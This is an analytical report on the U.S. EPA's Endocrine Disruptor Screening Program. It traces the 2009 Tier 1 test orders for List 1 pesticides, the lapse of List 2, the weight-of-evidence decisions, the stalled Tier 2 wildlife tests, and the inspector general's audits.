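Suppose, for illustration, that the screen flags 90 percent of real disruptors (*s* = 0.9) and 20 percent of other chemicals (*f* = 0.2). If one chemical in ten is a real disruptor, the screen flags 27 percent of the list, and a third of those are real disruptors. If half are, it flags 55 percent, and about four-fifths of those are real disruptors. The same tests therefore produce a larger share of false alarms when fewer of the listed chemicals are disruptors, as on a list drawn up without regard to hormones.

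EPA recommended Tier 2 tests for about 35 percent of the List 1 chemicals it screened. Because of how EPA chose these chemicals, that percentage is a better guide to what it would find in other widely used food pesticides than in chemicals already under suspicion. It is still a rough guide, since List 1 was not a random sample and 15 of its chemicals dropped out before screening. Consistent with the expectation of few positives, EPA's Cowles and Dix described the List 1 chemicals as having limited activity at the estrogen and androgen receptors in their June 2015 presentation, *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program*.

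### From order to data

EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Policies and Procedures for Initial Screening* (2009) explains who receives test orders and how recipients can respond. For an active ingredient, EPA sends orders to the "technical registrants", the companies that hold a license for the ingredient itself. It generally leaves out companies that only mix the ingredient into finished products. For an inert ingredient, EPA sends orders to every manufacturer and importer it can identify, including those that do not sell the chemical for use in pesticides.

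The order arrives by mail with a response form and a list of the other recipients. The company has 90 days to reply, plus 10 days for processing and mailing. It can give a different answer for each of the 11 assays.

| Response | What the company has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Run the tests | Produce new data using the protocols in the order |
| Cite existing data | Explain why earlier studies can replace an assay; EPA decides whether they do |
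| Join a consortium | Share the work with other recipients and file proof of the arrangement within 150 days; a formal offer to share the cost also counts |
| Claim a formulator's exemption | Show that it buys the chemical from a company that has agreed to test |
| Leave the market | Cancel the pesticide registration or remove the chemical from the product; the maker of an inert ingredient can stop making it or stop selling it for use in pesticides |
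| Contest the order | Show that the order does not apply, ask for an exemption or object to the tests |

Existing data can be results from the same assay, from a different assay that serves the same purpose, or from older animal studies relevant to hormones. EPA calls all of this "other scientifically relevant information". Members of the public could also submit studies within 90 days of an order.

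Companies that choose to test report on their progress after 12 months and submit their data after 24. EPA planned to grant extensions only for extraordinary testing problems that the company could not have expected or controlled. An objection does not necessarily pause the deadline. If a consortium fails to submit the data, EPA usually holds every member in violation. Only pesticide registrants risk having their sales suspended. Makers of inert ingredients who hold no registration instead face fines of up to $25,000 a day if they ignore an order.

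EPA also planned "catch-up" orders for companies that entered the market within 15 years of the first order. Otherwise, a newcomer could sell the chemical without sharing the cost of the data.

### Atrazine as an example

The weedkiller atrazine was among the first chemicals for which EPA ordered Tier 1 tests. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Test Orders* (2015) lists four orders for it, all dated October 29, 2009. They went to Syngenta Crop Protection, Agan Chemical, Drexel Chemical and Oxon Italia, with replies due 100 days later, on February 6, 2010.

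All four companies joined one consortium, which cited existing data for the whole Tier 1 battery. The final due date was October 29, 2011, but the table also gives a later date, February 10, 2012, for "the only Assay due". EPA had presumably accepted existing data for the other ten assays and wanted new data for one. By July 2015, EPA had marked the order as satisfied and required no Tier 2 data.

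The four orders for atrazine produced one set of data and one decision. The last deadline fell 27 months after EPA issued the orders, and EPA released its Tier 1 conclusions 40 months after that deadline.

Extensions like the one for atrazine were common. Of the first 25 pesticides in the table that yielded data, 20 had a later due date for at least one assay. Most of these extensions lasted between three months and a year, and the longest, for the insecticide tetrachlorvinphos, lasted almost 16 months. EPA had intended extensions to be exceptional, so either it relaxed its policy or the first round of testing ran into many unusual problems.

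### Counting orders and counting chemicals

EPA began the first round in October 2009 and planned to issue the last orders by February 26, 2010, according to its Federal Register announcement (2009). Cowles and Dix give the totals for orders and outcomes.

| | Active ingredients | Inert ingredients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals | 58 | 9 | 67 |
| Orders | 237 | 525 | 762 |
| Orders per chemical | about 4 | about 58 | about 11 |
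| Chemicals that dropped out | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Chemicals that yielded data | 50 | 2 | 52 |

More than two-thirds of the orders concerned nine chemicals. These included common solvents such as acetone and toluene, which many companies make or import, and EPA sent orders to all the companies it could find. Most manufacturers chose to stay out of the pesticide market. This was probably an easy choice for companies that had other customers for the chemical, because they only had to stop selling it for pesticide use and write that restriction into their contracts.

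If every recipient opted out, EPA would give the market six months' notice and then, unless someone agreed to test, remove the chemical from the list of permitted inert ingredients. This would end exposure through pesticides, but the chemical could still be sold for other uses without being screened. EPA had selected chemicals for List 1 by exposure, and five of the nine inert ingredients on it were phthalates, a group that includes chemicals known to lower testosterone. Only two inert ingredients yielded data, so at least three of the phthalates left the program through the opt-out without new Tier 1 results.

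The eight active ingredients left the screening program when companies cancelled their registrations. They included the insecticides disulfoton, methamidophos, methidathion and methyl parathion. EPA's status table records the cancellations but not the reasons, so it is unclear how many companies cancelled because of the cost of testing and how many had already planned to.

Most orders did not lead to separate tests, even for the pesticides that stayed. For example, EPA sent malathion orders to seven companies. Cheminova took on the data requirements, and the other six claimed exemptions as its customers. For the weedkiller 2,4-D, nine of ten recipients joined a consortium and the tenth got an exemption.

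It is therefore important to check whether a source counts orders or chemicals. The EPA Office of Inspector General refers in one chart to "52 EDSP Tier 1 test orders issued", but 52 is the number of chemicals that yielded data. *Failure to Launch* says EPA ordered tests for only 52 chemicals, in 2011, but the orders covered 67 chemicals and began in 2009. Even the total of 762 orders may be incomplete. EPA's order numbers had reached 962 by June 2011, when the agency sent two late orders for the insecticide bifenthrin, so either the total omits some later orders or the numbering has gaps.

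### Cost and laboratory capacity

In April 2009 EPA estimated that responding to an order would take a company 3,008 hours and cost $212,369 per chemical. That is about $71 an hour, so the estimate appears to cover staff time but not laboratory fees. It also assumes that the company takes every step the process might involve, from forming a consortium to requesting an extension. EPA put the total for all recipients at about $7.5 million a year for three years, or roughly $335,000 for each of the 67 chemicals.

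Laboratory fees would come on top of this. EPA (2026) lists the costs of related tests, including $60,800 for a test on the early life stages of freshwater fish, $310,600 for a tadpole and sediment test, and $835,400 for a test over the full life cycle of a fish. None of these is a Tier 1 assay, and the prices are much more recent than the first round. But Tier 1 has six assays that use live animals, so a laboratory bill of several hundred thousand dollars per chemical is plausible. These figures do not establish the actual price of the battery or how far EPA's estimates differed from the industry's.

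*Using in Vitro High Throughput Screening Assays to Identify Potential Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, a study that compared results from ToxCast's faster tests with Tier 1 results, opens with the concern that existing tests for thousands of chemicals "could require millions of dollars and decades". "Millions" is an understatement, since EPA estimated that the paperwork for just 67 chemicals would cost about $22 million.

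A company's costs depended heavily on how much existing data EPA accepted. AMVAC agreed to run all 11 assays on the weedkiller DCPA, while Bayer proposed to run one new assay on the insecticide cyfluthrin and cite existing data for the other ten. EPA apparently did not accept every such proposal in full. DuPont cited existing data for the insecticides methomyl and oxamyl, but the status table lists later due dates for four assays on each.

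Cowles and Dix report that EPA reviewed 504 assays and found only three unacceptable, one on fish and two on puberty in rats. Poor-quality submissions therefore cannot explain much of the delay in the first round. These counts do not include tests that laboratories had to repeat before submitting their results.

Laboratory capacity is harder to judge. The inspector general cites limited laboratory capacity and resources as reasons EPA worked from lists instead of ordering tests on every chemical at once. EPA issued nearly all its orders within four months and gave each the same two-year deadline, so most of the work came at the same time. A full battery for 52 chemicals would have required 572 assays, although existing data reduced the number needed. The many extensions suggest that laboratories had trouble keeping up, but they could also reflect difficulties with unfamiliar tests. Spreading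 the orders over two or three years would have eased the load in either case.

### List 2

In a report on the fiscal 2010 budget, the House Appropriations Committee directed EPA to publish a second list by October 30, 2010, while work on the first continued, and to issue 25 test orders a year from the new list, starting in fiscal 2011. If the committee meant orders in EPA's sense, 25 would have covered only about six pesticides a year at the average number of orders per pesticide on List 1. It more likely meant orders for 25 chemicals a year, which would have covered List 2 in four to five years.

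EPA published List 2 in June 2013, 31 months after the October 2010 deadline. The list had 109 chemicals: 41 pesticides and 68 others that EPA had identified under the drinking water law. Cowles and Dix give the total as 107 but do not explain the difference. According to *EPA Releases Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Assessments* (Hall, Campbell and Vergnes, 2015), EPA selected chemicals because they might be present in drinking water, because they were due for a routine review of their pesticide registration, or both. EPA again did not use suspected effects on hormones as a criterion.

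By February 2021, EPA had not issued any orders for List 2. The inspector general recommended that EPA either order Tier 1 tests for each chemical or publish for public comment an explanation of why it no longer needed the data. EPA agreed to do one or the other by September 30, 2025.

There is little sign that EPA ordered the tests. Its web page *Test Orders Response and Status Tracking*, last updated on December 2, 2025, two months after that deadline, describes the 2009–2010 orders for 67 chemicals but does not mention List 2. *Hypothesis-driven weight of evidence evaluation indicates ethylbenzene lacks endocrine disruption potential*, a paper that cites work from 2023, still describes ethylbenzene as a List 2 chemical prioritized for Tier 1. Since 2024, EPA has sent data call-ins for a new priority group of pesticides. EPA most likely let List 2 lapse, although the list's absence from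 the web page does not prove that EPA never issued an order.

The 68 chemicals from the drinking water law may have been part of the difficulty. EPA wrote its 2009 procedures for pesticide ingredients and left open whether they would suit other chemicals. Industrial chemicals can also have many makers. At the List 1 average of 58 orders per inert ingredient, 68 such chemicals would have required almost 4,000 orders.

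Another possible reason is that EPA was waiting for faster tests. Cowles and Dix presented a "pivot" to high-throughput methods in 2015, and Hall and colleagues expected these methods to affect which List 2 chemicals EPA ordered tests for first, and when. But the estrogen model could replace only three of the 11 assays, so EPA would still have needed most of the original battery.

Neither reason explains why EPA did nothing about the 41 pesticides. It had validated assays for them, the legal authority to order the tests, and a procedure it had already used. At four orders per pesticide, EPA would have had to send about 164 orders, fewer than the 237 it had sent to pesticide makers in the first round.

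## From screening result to follow-up testing

Once companies had submitted Tier 1 data on 52 chemicals, EPA had to decide which ones needed a Tier 2 study. Results from the eleven assays rarely all agree, so the decision depends on how reviewers handle conflicts. The House committee report that asked for List 2 also directed EPA to publish its criteria for these decisions by October 30, 2010. EPA announced a draft five days late. In June 2011, three trade groups, including the pesticide makers' association CropLife America, petitioned EPA to explain how it would make its decisions. EPA announced the final criteria that September in *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Weight-of-Evidence Guidance Document; Notice of Availability* (2011), a month before the first test results were due. Companies had therefore started their tests without knowing exactly how EPA would interpret the results,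 but EPA finalized its criteria before most of the data came in.

### How EPA weighs the evidence

The 2011 guidance sets out general principles, which committees of EPA scientists apply to one chemical at a time. The evidence includes the Tier 1 assays, the toxicity studies that companies must submit to license a pesticide, and published research of sufficient quality. Cowles and Dix described the review in their June 2015 presentation. It went roughly as follows:

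1. EPA scientists write an evaluation of each assay. The Health Effects Division handled the nine assays that use cells, tissue, enzymes or rats, and the Environmental Fate and Effects Division handled the fish and tadpole assays.
2. A committee checks that reviewers have interpreted similar results in the same way for different chemicals.
3. Reviewers sort the results into estrogen, androgen and thyroid effects and compare them with the older studies.
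4. They identify the doses at which the animals were generally ill, and give little weight to hormonal changes at those doses.
5. A second committee reaches a conclusion for each hormone system and recommends Tier 2 tests or none.

The evaluations of individual assays ran from January 2012 to October 2013. EPA then spent 14 months on the 52 weight-of-evidence assessments and another six months checking and revising them. The checks led it to reconsider its recommendations for two chemicals.

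Step 4 matters because poisoning can itself disturb hormones. A rat that stops eating may reach puberty late even if the chemical has no direct effect on its hormones. In 2013 EPA's outside scientific panel advised giving "little, if any, weight" to signs of endocrine disruption in overtly poisoned animals. EPA counted deaths, tremors, abnormal swimming and, in mammals, a loss of at least 10 percent of body weight as signs of overt toxicity. Sometimes one sign was enough to discount a dose. In the fish test, reviewers generally considered weight loss together with other signs.

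This rule works much like the filter for dying cells in the ToxCast models and carries a similar risk. A chemical can poison an animal and directly disturb its hormones at the same dose. If the laboratory tested no lower dose at which the hormonal effect appeared alone, reviewers may discount a real effect.

Before moving a chemical with a positive result to Tier 2, EPA also considers whether more data could change how it regulates the chemical. Cowles and Dix explained that EPA recommended no further testing for human health if its safety limits were already based on another harm, such as liver or nerve damage, that occurred at much lower doses than the hormonal effects. For wildlife, it recommended no further testing if it already had a usable no-effect concentration or data similar to those from a Tier 2 study.

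Suppose a pesticide damages the liver at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and rats in Tier 1 tests show thyroid changes at 60. EPA bases the safety limit on the liver damage, so a Tier 2 thyroid study would change the limit only if it found harm below 2. That is unlikely with such a large gap, but still possible because Tier 1 assays are short, miss much of early development, and do not establish the lowest harmful dose. The argument for skipping Tier 2 therefore gets weaker as the gap shrinks.

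Whether the guidance had enough outside review is disputed. EPA said it revised the draft after public and peer review comments, but an advocacy group objected in CRE's *EPA’s EDSP Guidance and Evaluation Procedures Violate OMB Requirements* that only EPA employees had done the peer review. EPA's outside panel examined the approach at a four-day meeting in July 2013, almost two years after the final guidance but before EPA began writing the 52 assessments.

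### The method applied to "Chemical X"

Cowles and Dix illustrated the method with the estrogen evidence for an unnamed pesticide, "Chemical X". Their table has a row for each test and a column for each effect. Reviewers can therefore look across a row to see whether the effects in one test fit together, and down a column to see whether different tests agree about one effect. The main Tier 1 results were:

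| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Estrogen receptor binding | Equivocal |
| Estrogen receptor transcriptional activation | Negative |
| Aromatase | Negative |
| Steroidogenesis | Positive |
| Uterotrophic | Negative |
| Female pubertal | Negative on six measures, including age at puberty and weight of the uterus |
| Fish short-term reproduction | 44 percent fewer eggs at the middle concentration; 1.3 percent lower fertility at the high one; mostly negative otherwise |

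The evidence that Chemical X acts like estrogen is poor. It may bind weakly to the estrogen receptor, but it did not activate the receptor in cells or enlarge the uterus in rats.

The positive steroidogenesis result raises the separate possibility that the chemical changes how much hormone the body makes. If it did so strongly in mammals, the female pubertal assay, which uses intact rats, should have shown some effect, but it showed none. A human-health study of estrogen effects would be hard to justify on these results.

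The fish results are harder to interpret. Egg production fell by 44 percent, a large drop that a change in hormone production could explain. But illness or stress can also reduce egg laying, and most other measures in the fish did not change. Reviewers would need to check whether the fish were ill at that concentration, and then whether EPA already had a longer fish study that covered reproduction. If the fish were healthy and EPA had no such study, there would be a reasonable case for the Tier 2 medaka test.

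Cowles and Dix did not give EPA's conclusion on Chemical X. Reviewers could defend either recommendation on these results, so the outcome depends heavily on their judgment. EPA also had to repeat the analysis for androgen and thyroid effects before reaching an overall decision on a chemical.

### The June 2015 results

In its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments*, EPA found no evidence that 20 of the 52 chemicals could interact with any of the three hormone systems. Another 14 showed possible interaction, but EPA concluded from existing data that they did not pose risks. It recommended Tier 2 tests for the remaining 18.

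Of the 52 chemicals screened, 32 (62 percent) showed possible interaction with the endocrine system, but only 18 (35 percent) went on to Tier 2. EPA judged from existing data that the other 14 did not need Tier 2 testing. The accuracy of those judgments therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the assays.

For human health, EPA chose studies of specific organs instead of the full rat reproduction study. Most were comparative thyroid assays, which compare a chemical's effects on the thyroid in adult and young animals. EPA did not recommend the quail test for any chemical.

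| Recommended study | Number | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative thyroid assay | 4 | DCPA, dimethoate, linuron, metribuzin |
| Special study of androgen-related effects in adult males | 1 | Cypermethrin |
| Medaka reproduction test | 13 | Carbaryl, cypermethrin, dichlobenil, flutolanil, folpet, iprodione, linuron, metalaxyl, myclobutanil, o-phenylphenol, PCNB, propiconazole, tebuconazole |
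| Larval amphibian test | 5 | Chlorothalonil, DCPA, linuron, metribuzin, propargite |
| Total | 23 | 18 different chemicals |

The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 23 studies. Five concern human health and 18 concern wildlife. The wildlife studies cover 17 chemicals because linuron needed two. The figures in EPA's summary of the tests add up to 22 because they leave out the special study of cypermethrin.

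Cowles and Dix gave slightly different figures, with 12 medaka tests and six amphibian tests. The total is still 18, so EPA may have switched one chemical to the other test, or someone may have miscounted.

The sources also differ on which of the 18 chemicals needed no wildlife test. EPA's table lists dimethoate, while its 2021 reply to the inspector general names DCPA. The table recommends an amphibian test for DCPA, so the reply is probably wrong, unless EPA had changed the recommendation by then.

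### The five human-health studies

By early 2021, EPA had decided that three of the five chemicals no longer needed a human-health study. It still wanted data on the other two but had not received any. The inspector general's evaluation does not name the chemicals or explain why EPA dropped the three studies.

The evaluation is also inconsistent about whether EPA ever ordered the two remaining studies. One of its tables states that EPA had issued no Tier 2 test orders, while the text reports orders for human-health studies of two pesticides. The most likely explanation is that EPA demanded these studies through data call-ins under FIFRA rather than test orders under section 408(p). A strict count of EDSP orders would then be zero, even though two companies were legally required to produce data. But the inspector general uses "test orders" in both places, so the evaluation does not settle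 the question.

The history of the weedkiller DCPA supports this explanation. In 2013, EPA demanded a thyroid study of DCPA through a data call-in, two years before recommending one under the EDSP. The manufacturer, AMVAC, did not submit the study until 2022. In August 2024, EPA suspended DCPA by emergency order because of the risk to thyroid function in unborn babies. At least one of the 23 recommended studies was therefore important for public health, though EPA obtained it under the licensing law.

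EPA had already dealt with some hormonal effects through pesticide licensing. It regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides on the basis of endocrine effects between August 1999 and September 2009, according to figures the inspector general took from a 2010 EPA report to Congress. EPA may therefore have considered a pesticide's effects on hormones even without a Tier 2 study, but it may lack the data to judge whether the existing limits are strict enough.

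*Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) List 1 Screening Conclusions*, which EPA published in October 2023, explains the agency's decisions on human estrogen, androgen and thyroid effects. EPA's November presentation, *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Update* (2023), described the human review as concluded for all 52 chemicals. Former EPA staff responded in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EPA’s White Paper “Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)”* (2024). They wrote in one passage that EPA still lacked adequate human-health data on five List 1 chemicals, and in another, consistent with EPA's presentation, that EPA no longer considered further tests of those five necessary.

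### The re-evaluation of the wildlife tests

EPA had not ordered any of the 18 wildlife studies by early 2021. The lack of final test guidelines explains only the first two months of this delay, since EPA issued them in August 2015. That month it also asked the White House budget office to approve the collection of Tier 2 data, as the Paperwork Reduction Act requires. At the time, EPA said publicly that it planned to require the tests.

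Instead, EPA's pesticide office re-evaluated the Tier 1 data using different criteria. An EDSP manager told the inspector general that neither the public nor EPA's outside scientific panel had reviewed the new approach. In its draft, the office proposed that none of the wildlife studies was needed. The re-evaluation was still unfinished in June 2021.

The inspector general objected to both the timing and the scope, concluding that they could create an appearance of bias. In 2011 it had urged EPA to settle its criteria before receiving the Tier 1 data, to avoid suspicion that the agency had chosen them to produce a preferred result. EPA did so and applied the criteria in 2015, but changed them after learning which chemicals they had flagged. It also re-examined only the 17 chemicals recommended for wildlife tests, not the other 35.

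EPA had recommended no Tier 2 tests for 34 of the 35 chemicals, although the evaluation describes all 35 this way. The other, dimethoate according to EPA's table, needed a human-health study but no wildlife study.

### Why re-examining only the positives is one-sided

In a hypothetical group of 50 chemicals, ten are endocrine disruptors. The first review flags eight of them, along with ten harmless chemicals. It clears the remaining 32, including the other two disruptors.

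Reviewers then adopt new criteria and apply them only to the 18 flagged chemicals. They keep seven of the eight disruptors and three of the ten harmless chemicals. False positives fall from ten to three, but missed disruptors rise from two to three, because the second review drops one disruptor and doesn't re-examine the two that the first review missed.

If the reviewers apply the new criteria to all 50 chemicals, they may also catch one of the two missed disruptors and wrongly flag two harmless chemicals that the first review had cleared. The results would then be:

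| Review | Chemicals flagged | Harmless chemicals flagged | Disruptors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First review | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Second review of the 18 flagged chemicals | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Second review of all 50 chemicals | 13 | 5 | 2 |

Whatever the exact numbers, reviewers who look only at flagged chemicals can remove chemicals from the list but never add any. They may therefore reduce false positives, but even excellent criteria would not let them correct false negatives from the first review. They may also create new false negatives by removing chemicals that were correctly flagged.

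EPA's draft was an extreme case because it would have removed all 17 chemicals from the list for wildlife testing. This would have eliminated every false positive, but it would also have made every real wildlife disruptor among them a false negative unless another study detected it.

Like the re-evaluation, Tier 2 examines only the chemicals that Tier 1 flagged, so the whole tiered design is one-sided. But Tier 2 adds new data, while the re-evaluation mainly reinterpreted data that EPA already had. The re-evaluation would have given chemicals a second chance to leave the process without the Tier 2 testing that was supposed to settle the question.

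A second look can still be reasonable before companies spend money and use animals on 18 studies. EPA could have avoided most of the problem by publishing the new criteria first and then applying them to all 52 chemicals. This would have taken fairly little extra work, since EPA already had the data.

### EPA's reasons

EPA has published little about why it reconsidered the wildlife tests. In its 2021 reply, it did not defend the new criteria or the decision to re-examine only 17 chemicals. It agreed that the public should be able to comment on any changes and promised to publish its decisions by the end of 2023.

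EPA's other documents give two reasons that could support a second look: hormonal changes in poisoned fish are weak evidence, and a new study is unnecessary if existing data cover the same effects. EPA had already taken both into account in 2015, so they would justify reversing all 17 recommendations only if the first reviewers had applied them badly or important new data had arrived. EPA has not publicly shown that either happened.

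In its 2023 notice, EPA gave reasons for dealing with effects on humans before effects on wildlife. It understands hormonal effects better in humans than in most wildlife, and the program covers many bird, fish and amphibian species. EPA also expects other measures, particularly those protecting endangered species, to reduce wildlife's exposure to pesticides, and its scientists are developing ways to predict effects in wild species from tests on laboratory animals.

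These are sensible reasons for setting priorities when resources are limited, but less convincing reasons for dropping the tests. If EPA understands wildlife hormones less well, it needs fish and amphibian data all the more. Lower exposure reduces the risk, but EPA cannot tell whether the remaining exposure is safe without knowing what dose causes harm.

### Where the 17 chemicals stand

EPA does not seem to have adopted the draft re-evaluation. In its November 2023 presentation, EPA said it had enough data to assess wildlife effects for 35 of the 52 chemicals and still recommended more tests for the other 17, the same numbers as in 2015. It left the 17 to future updates of the program and gave no date.

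The Environmental Protection Network broadly supported putting human health first, but it asked EPA for a timeline for finishing the wildlife assessments. It pointed out that the evidence on the List 1 chemicals was more rigorous because they had been through the full Tier 1 battery, whereas EPA had chosen its new priority group from ToxCast results. The network also suggested inviting new public comments on the List 1 chemicals, since more than ten years of research had probably produced relevant studies.

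EPA had told the inspector general that it would begin issuing any necessary Tier 2 orders by September 30, 2024. Eighteen months after that date, it had still not made final decisions on whether the tests were necessary. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Tier 1 Screening Determinations*, a web page last updated on March 30, 2026, states that these "final decisions will be made". But EPA's page on the 2015 results, last updated four months later, still lists all 23 studies as tests the agency "will require".

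## Staff, money, oversight and lawsuits

In June 2015, EPA's scientists recommended 23 Tier 2 studies. It was up to managers in the pesticide office, and in the Office of Chemical Safety and Pollution Prevention above it, whether to order the tests, and section 408(p) set no deadline for their decision. Until an order arrived, manufacturers did not have to start a study under the program and could keep selling the pesticides.

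### What happens while an assessment is unfinished

EPA licenses pesticides under FIFRA and re-examines each license every 15 years in a process called registration review. An unfinished endocrine assessment does not suspend the license, and EPA can complete most of the review before the assessment is done. In November 2022, for example, it proposed a decision on the insecticide carbaryl, for which it had recommended a fish study seven years earlier, and stated that it was making no safety findings connected with the endocrine screening.

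The carbaryl example comes from the Center for Food Safety's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022), which six nonprofit groups filed against EPA. All five pesticides with recommended human-health studies were still on sale when the groups sued. The groups cite EPA estimates of annual use: more than 2 million pounds of cypermethrin, 1.8 million of dimethoate, 1.4 million of metribuzin and between 1 million and 1.8 million of DCPA. Use of chlorothalonil, a fungicide with a recommended amphibian test, was about 12 million pounds.

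These amounts suggest wide exposure but don't establish harm. The complaint's toxicology is also weak in at least one place. It lists propanil, a different weedkiller, as another name for DCPA, and seems to cite research on propanil as evidence about DCPA.

The manufacturer gains from delay because it keeps its sales, puts off paying for the study, and avoids a result that might restrict the product. If the chemical is harmful, delay hurts farmworkers, people who eat treated food, and wildlife. Even if it is harmless, delay burdens people who take precautions they don't know are unnecessary. The plaintiffs described members who pay more for organic food, and farmworkers who must choose between costly protection, leaving their jobs, and accepting the risk.

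Nobody has reliably estimated the cost of slow screening. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites a 2016 study in *The Lancet* that estimated the annual US cost of endocrine-disrupting pesticides at $42 billion. That figure covers all exposure to them, and faster screening would have prevented only part of the cost.

The same default applies to new products. The number of registered pesticides rose from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, and EPA did not routinely require Tier 1 data from applicants. The inspector general recommended that EPA consider making the data a standard condition of a license. This would reverse the incentive for new pesticides, because applicants could not start selling until they had done the tests.

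### Who could force a decision

EPA's managers could order tests at any time. Congress, the inspector general and the courts each had some influence, but none could get a test ordered quickly.

Congress gave EPA instructions through committee reports, which accompany spending bills but are not law. In one, the House Appropriations Committee told EPA to issue 25 List 2 orders a year, but EPA issued none. In another, the committee asked for annual progress reports. According to the Center for Food Safety, EPA sent them in 2008, 2009 and 2010 and then stopped. The committee could have responded by cutting the program's budget, but that was unlikely to speed up testing.

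The committee also gave EPA conflicting instructions. In 2010 it asked for more test orders and for a re-evaluation of the tests, and in 2012 it again pressed EPA to adopt more efficient screens. EPA said on its website that it would assess how the Tier 1 battery had performed before routinely ordering more tests. Managers who wanted to wait for better methods could therefore cite Congress for support.

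EPA's inspector general examined the EDSP twice, ten years apart. An inspector general can publish recommendations but cannot order managers to carry them out.

| | 2011 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Had EPA planned and done the research and testing needed to regulate endocrine disruptors? | How far had EPA got in testing all pesticides and acting on the results? |
| Main finding | EPA had not determined whether any chemical was a potential endocrine disruptor | Testing had stalled |
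| Management | No management plan, outcome measures or annual reviews | No current plan or measures, and no evidence of annual reviews |
| Recommendations | 6 | 10 |
| EPA's response | Agreed to corrective actions | Agreed to corrective actions |

### What lapsed after 2014

The first audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), came only 18 months after EPA sent out the first test orders. Its main finding was slightly unfair, because EPA could not yet have had a full set of results. Its criticism of management was stronger, because without a plan or measures of progress, neither EPA nor anyone else could tell whether the program was on schedule.

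The six recommendations were to define which chemicals the program covered, standardize how EPA set priorities, finalize the criteria for judging test results, adopt measures of progress, write a management plan, and review the program every year. EPA and the inspector general exchanged three rounds of letters about how EPA would carry them out. EPA finished the Tier 1 criteria that September and published management plans in 2012 and 2014.

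Center for Food Safety sets out the schedule in the 2014 plan:

| Task | Planned dates |
| --- | --- |
| Tier 2 tests for List 1 | 2014–2015 |
| Tier 1 tests for List 2 | 2014–2016 |
| Scientific review of the List 2 results | 2017–2019 |
| Tier 1 tests for a new List 3 | 2018–2020 |
| Risk assessments for List 1 | 2020 |

The plaintiffs allege that EPA missed all of these targets. The first was unrealistic from the start, since EPA did not decide which chemicals needed Tier 2 until June 2015 and did not finish the wildlife test guidelines until that August. EPA had promised to update the plan every year but never did. With working annual reviews, it would have noticed the problem and moved the date.

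The EPA Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that both the program's plan and its measures of progress had lapsed. EPA staff drafted a new plan in 2018 and gave it to their office's leaders in 2019, but the leaders never finalized it. None of the people the inspector general interviewed could produce a document from any past annual review. EPA had also published no technical documents on the program for public comment since 2015 and had left most of the program's website unchanged since 2017.

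EPA responded to the first audit for about three years. The inspector general had checked that EPA's promises were acceptable, but EPA could later stop keeping them without automatic consequences.

### Staff and money

For the second evaluation, the inspector general reviewed documents and interviewed staff and managers between December 2020 and June 2021. In fiscal 2021 the program had $7.5 million and about four full-time staff. EPA's budget staff thought the money could support at least seven.

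That comes to almost $1.9 million per staff member, so most of the budget must have gone to something other than the four salaries. The inspector general did not break it down. The money most likely went to research on new methods, which EPA described as its focus over the previous decade. A former director of the program likewise said that its performance plan since 2015 had covered only the development and validation of faster tests and computer models, according to interview notes that the plaintiffs obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

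Lack of money is a weak explanation for the missing test orders, because companies pay for the tests, while EPA pays to prepare the orders and review the results. Reviewing a large batch takes many scientists. Four people could not have done it alone, but the pesticide office's science divisions had done most of the review for List 1.

Staff and managers gave the inspector general a different explanation, saying that the leaders of the chemical safety office had not supported the program. One staff member reported being told to treat the program as if the budget had eliminated it, although Congress, which decides what agencies receive, had funded it. In the interview notes, an employee described repeated instructions to "adhere to the reality of zero funding in the President's budget", which is a proposal to Congress.

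EPA has largely confirmed these accounts, though they came from only a few people and the inspector general did not publish a written instruction. In its 2021 reply, the agency acknowledged that the chemical safety office's previous leaders had tried to avoid fully carrying out the program or using all of its funding. EPA (2024) added that staff had received minimal support from leaders in the previous administration, and that presidential budgets had repeatedly proposed ending the program's funding. The officials who made these admissions served under a new president and had some interest in blaming their predecessors, but their statements match what career staff had told the inspector general.

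The instruction explains at most part of the delay. The first Trump administration took office in January 2017, but EPA had ordered no List 2 tests in the preceding three and a half years and no wildlife tests in the 17 months after it finished the guidelines. One employee told the inspector general that the program "was ready to go with List 2" but that EPA lacked the institutional will to issue the orders. Staff also described List 2 as stale by 2021 because EPA had timed it to match the registration reviews of its pesticides. The plaintiffs dispute this, pointing out that those reviews remained unfinished for nearly all pesticides.

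Part of the trouble was probably that the pesticide office doubted the tests were needed. An employee said the office believed that ordinary licensing studies already reveal endocrine disruption and that EPA had adequately evaluated about 95 percent of active ingredients. Until October 2020, the office shared responsibility for the EDSP with a separate science policy office. A reorganization then gave the pesticide office sole responsibility, although by the employee's account it saw the least need for the program.

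### The ten recommendations of 2021

EPA accepted all ten recommendations and set a due date for each. The inspector general then classified them as "resolved", which meant only that EPA had proposed an acceptable plan. The table compares the due dates with what EPA has since published.

| | Recommendation | Due | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Order Tier 1 tests for List 2 or explain why not | September 2025 | Little sign of either |
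| 2 | Decide whether to make Tier 1 data a standard licensing requirement | September 2024 | Unclear; EPA has demanded data through individual notices |
| 3 | Order the List 1 Tier 2 tests or explain why not | September 2024 | Human-health decisions explained in October 2023; wildlife decisions still open in March 2026 |
| 4 | Publish the wildlife re-evaluation for comment | December 2023 | Final wildlife decisions still open in March 2026 |
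| 5 | Write a strategic plan | September 2022 | Issued October 2023 |
| 6 | Set measures of progress | October 2024 | Unclear |
| 7 | Review the program every year | September 2022 | Unclear |
| 8 | Answer the 2015 comments and publish a white paper | December 2021 | Published January 2023, the white paper as a draft |
| 9 | Set a procedure for working with other EPA offices | September 2021 | Unclear |
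| 10 | Update the website | December 2021 | Updated, with a tracking page added in January 2025 |

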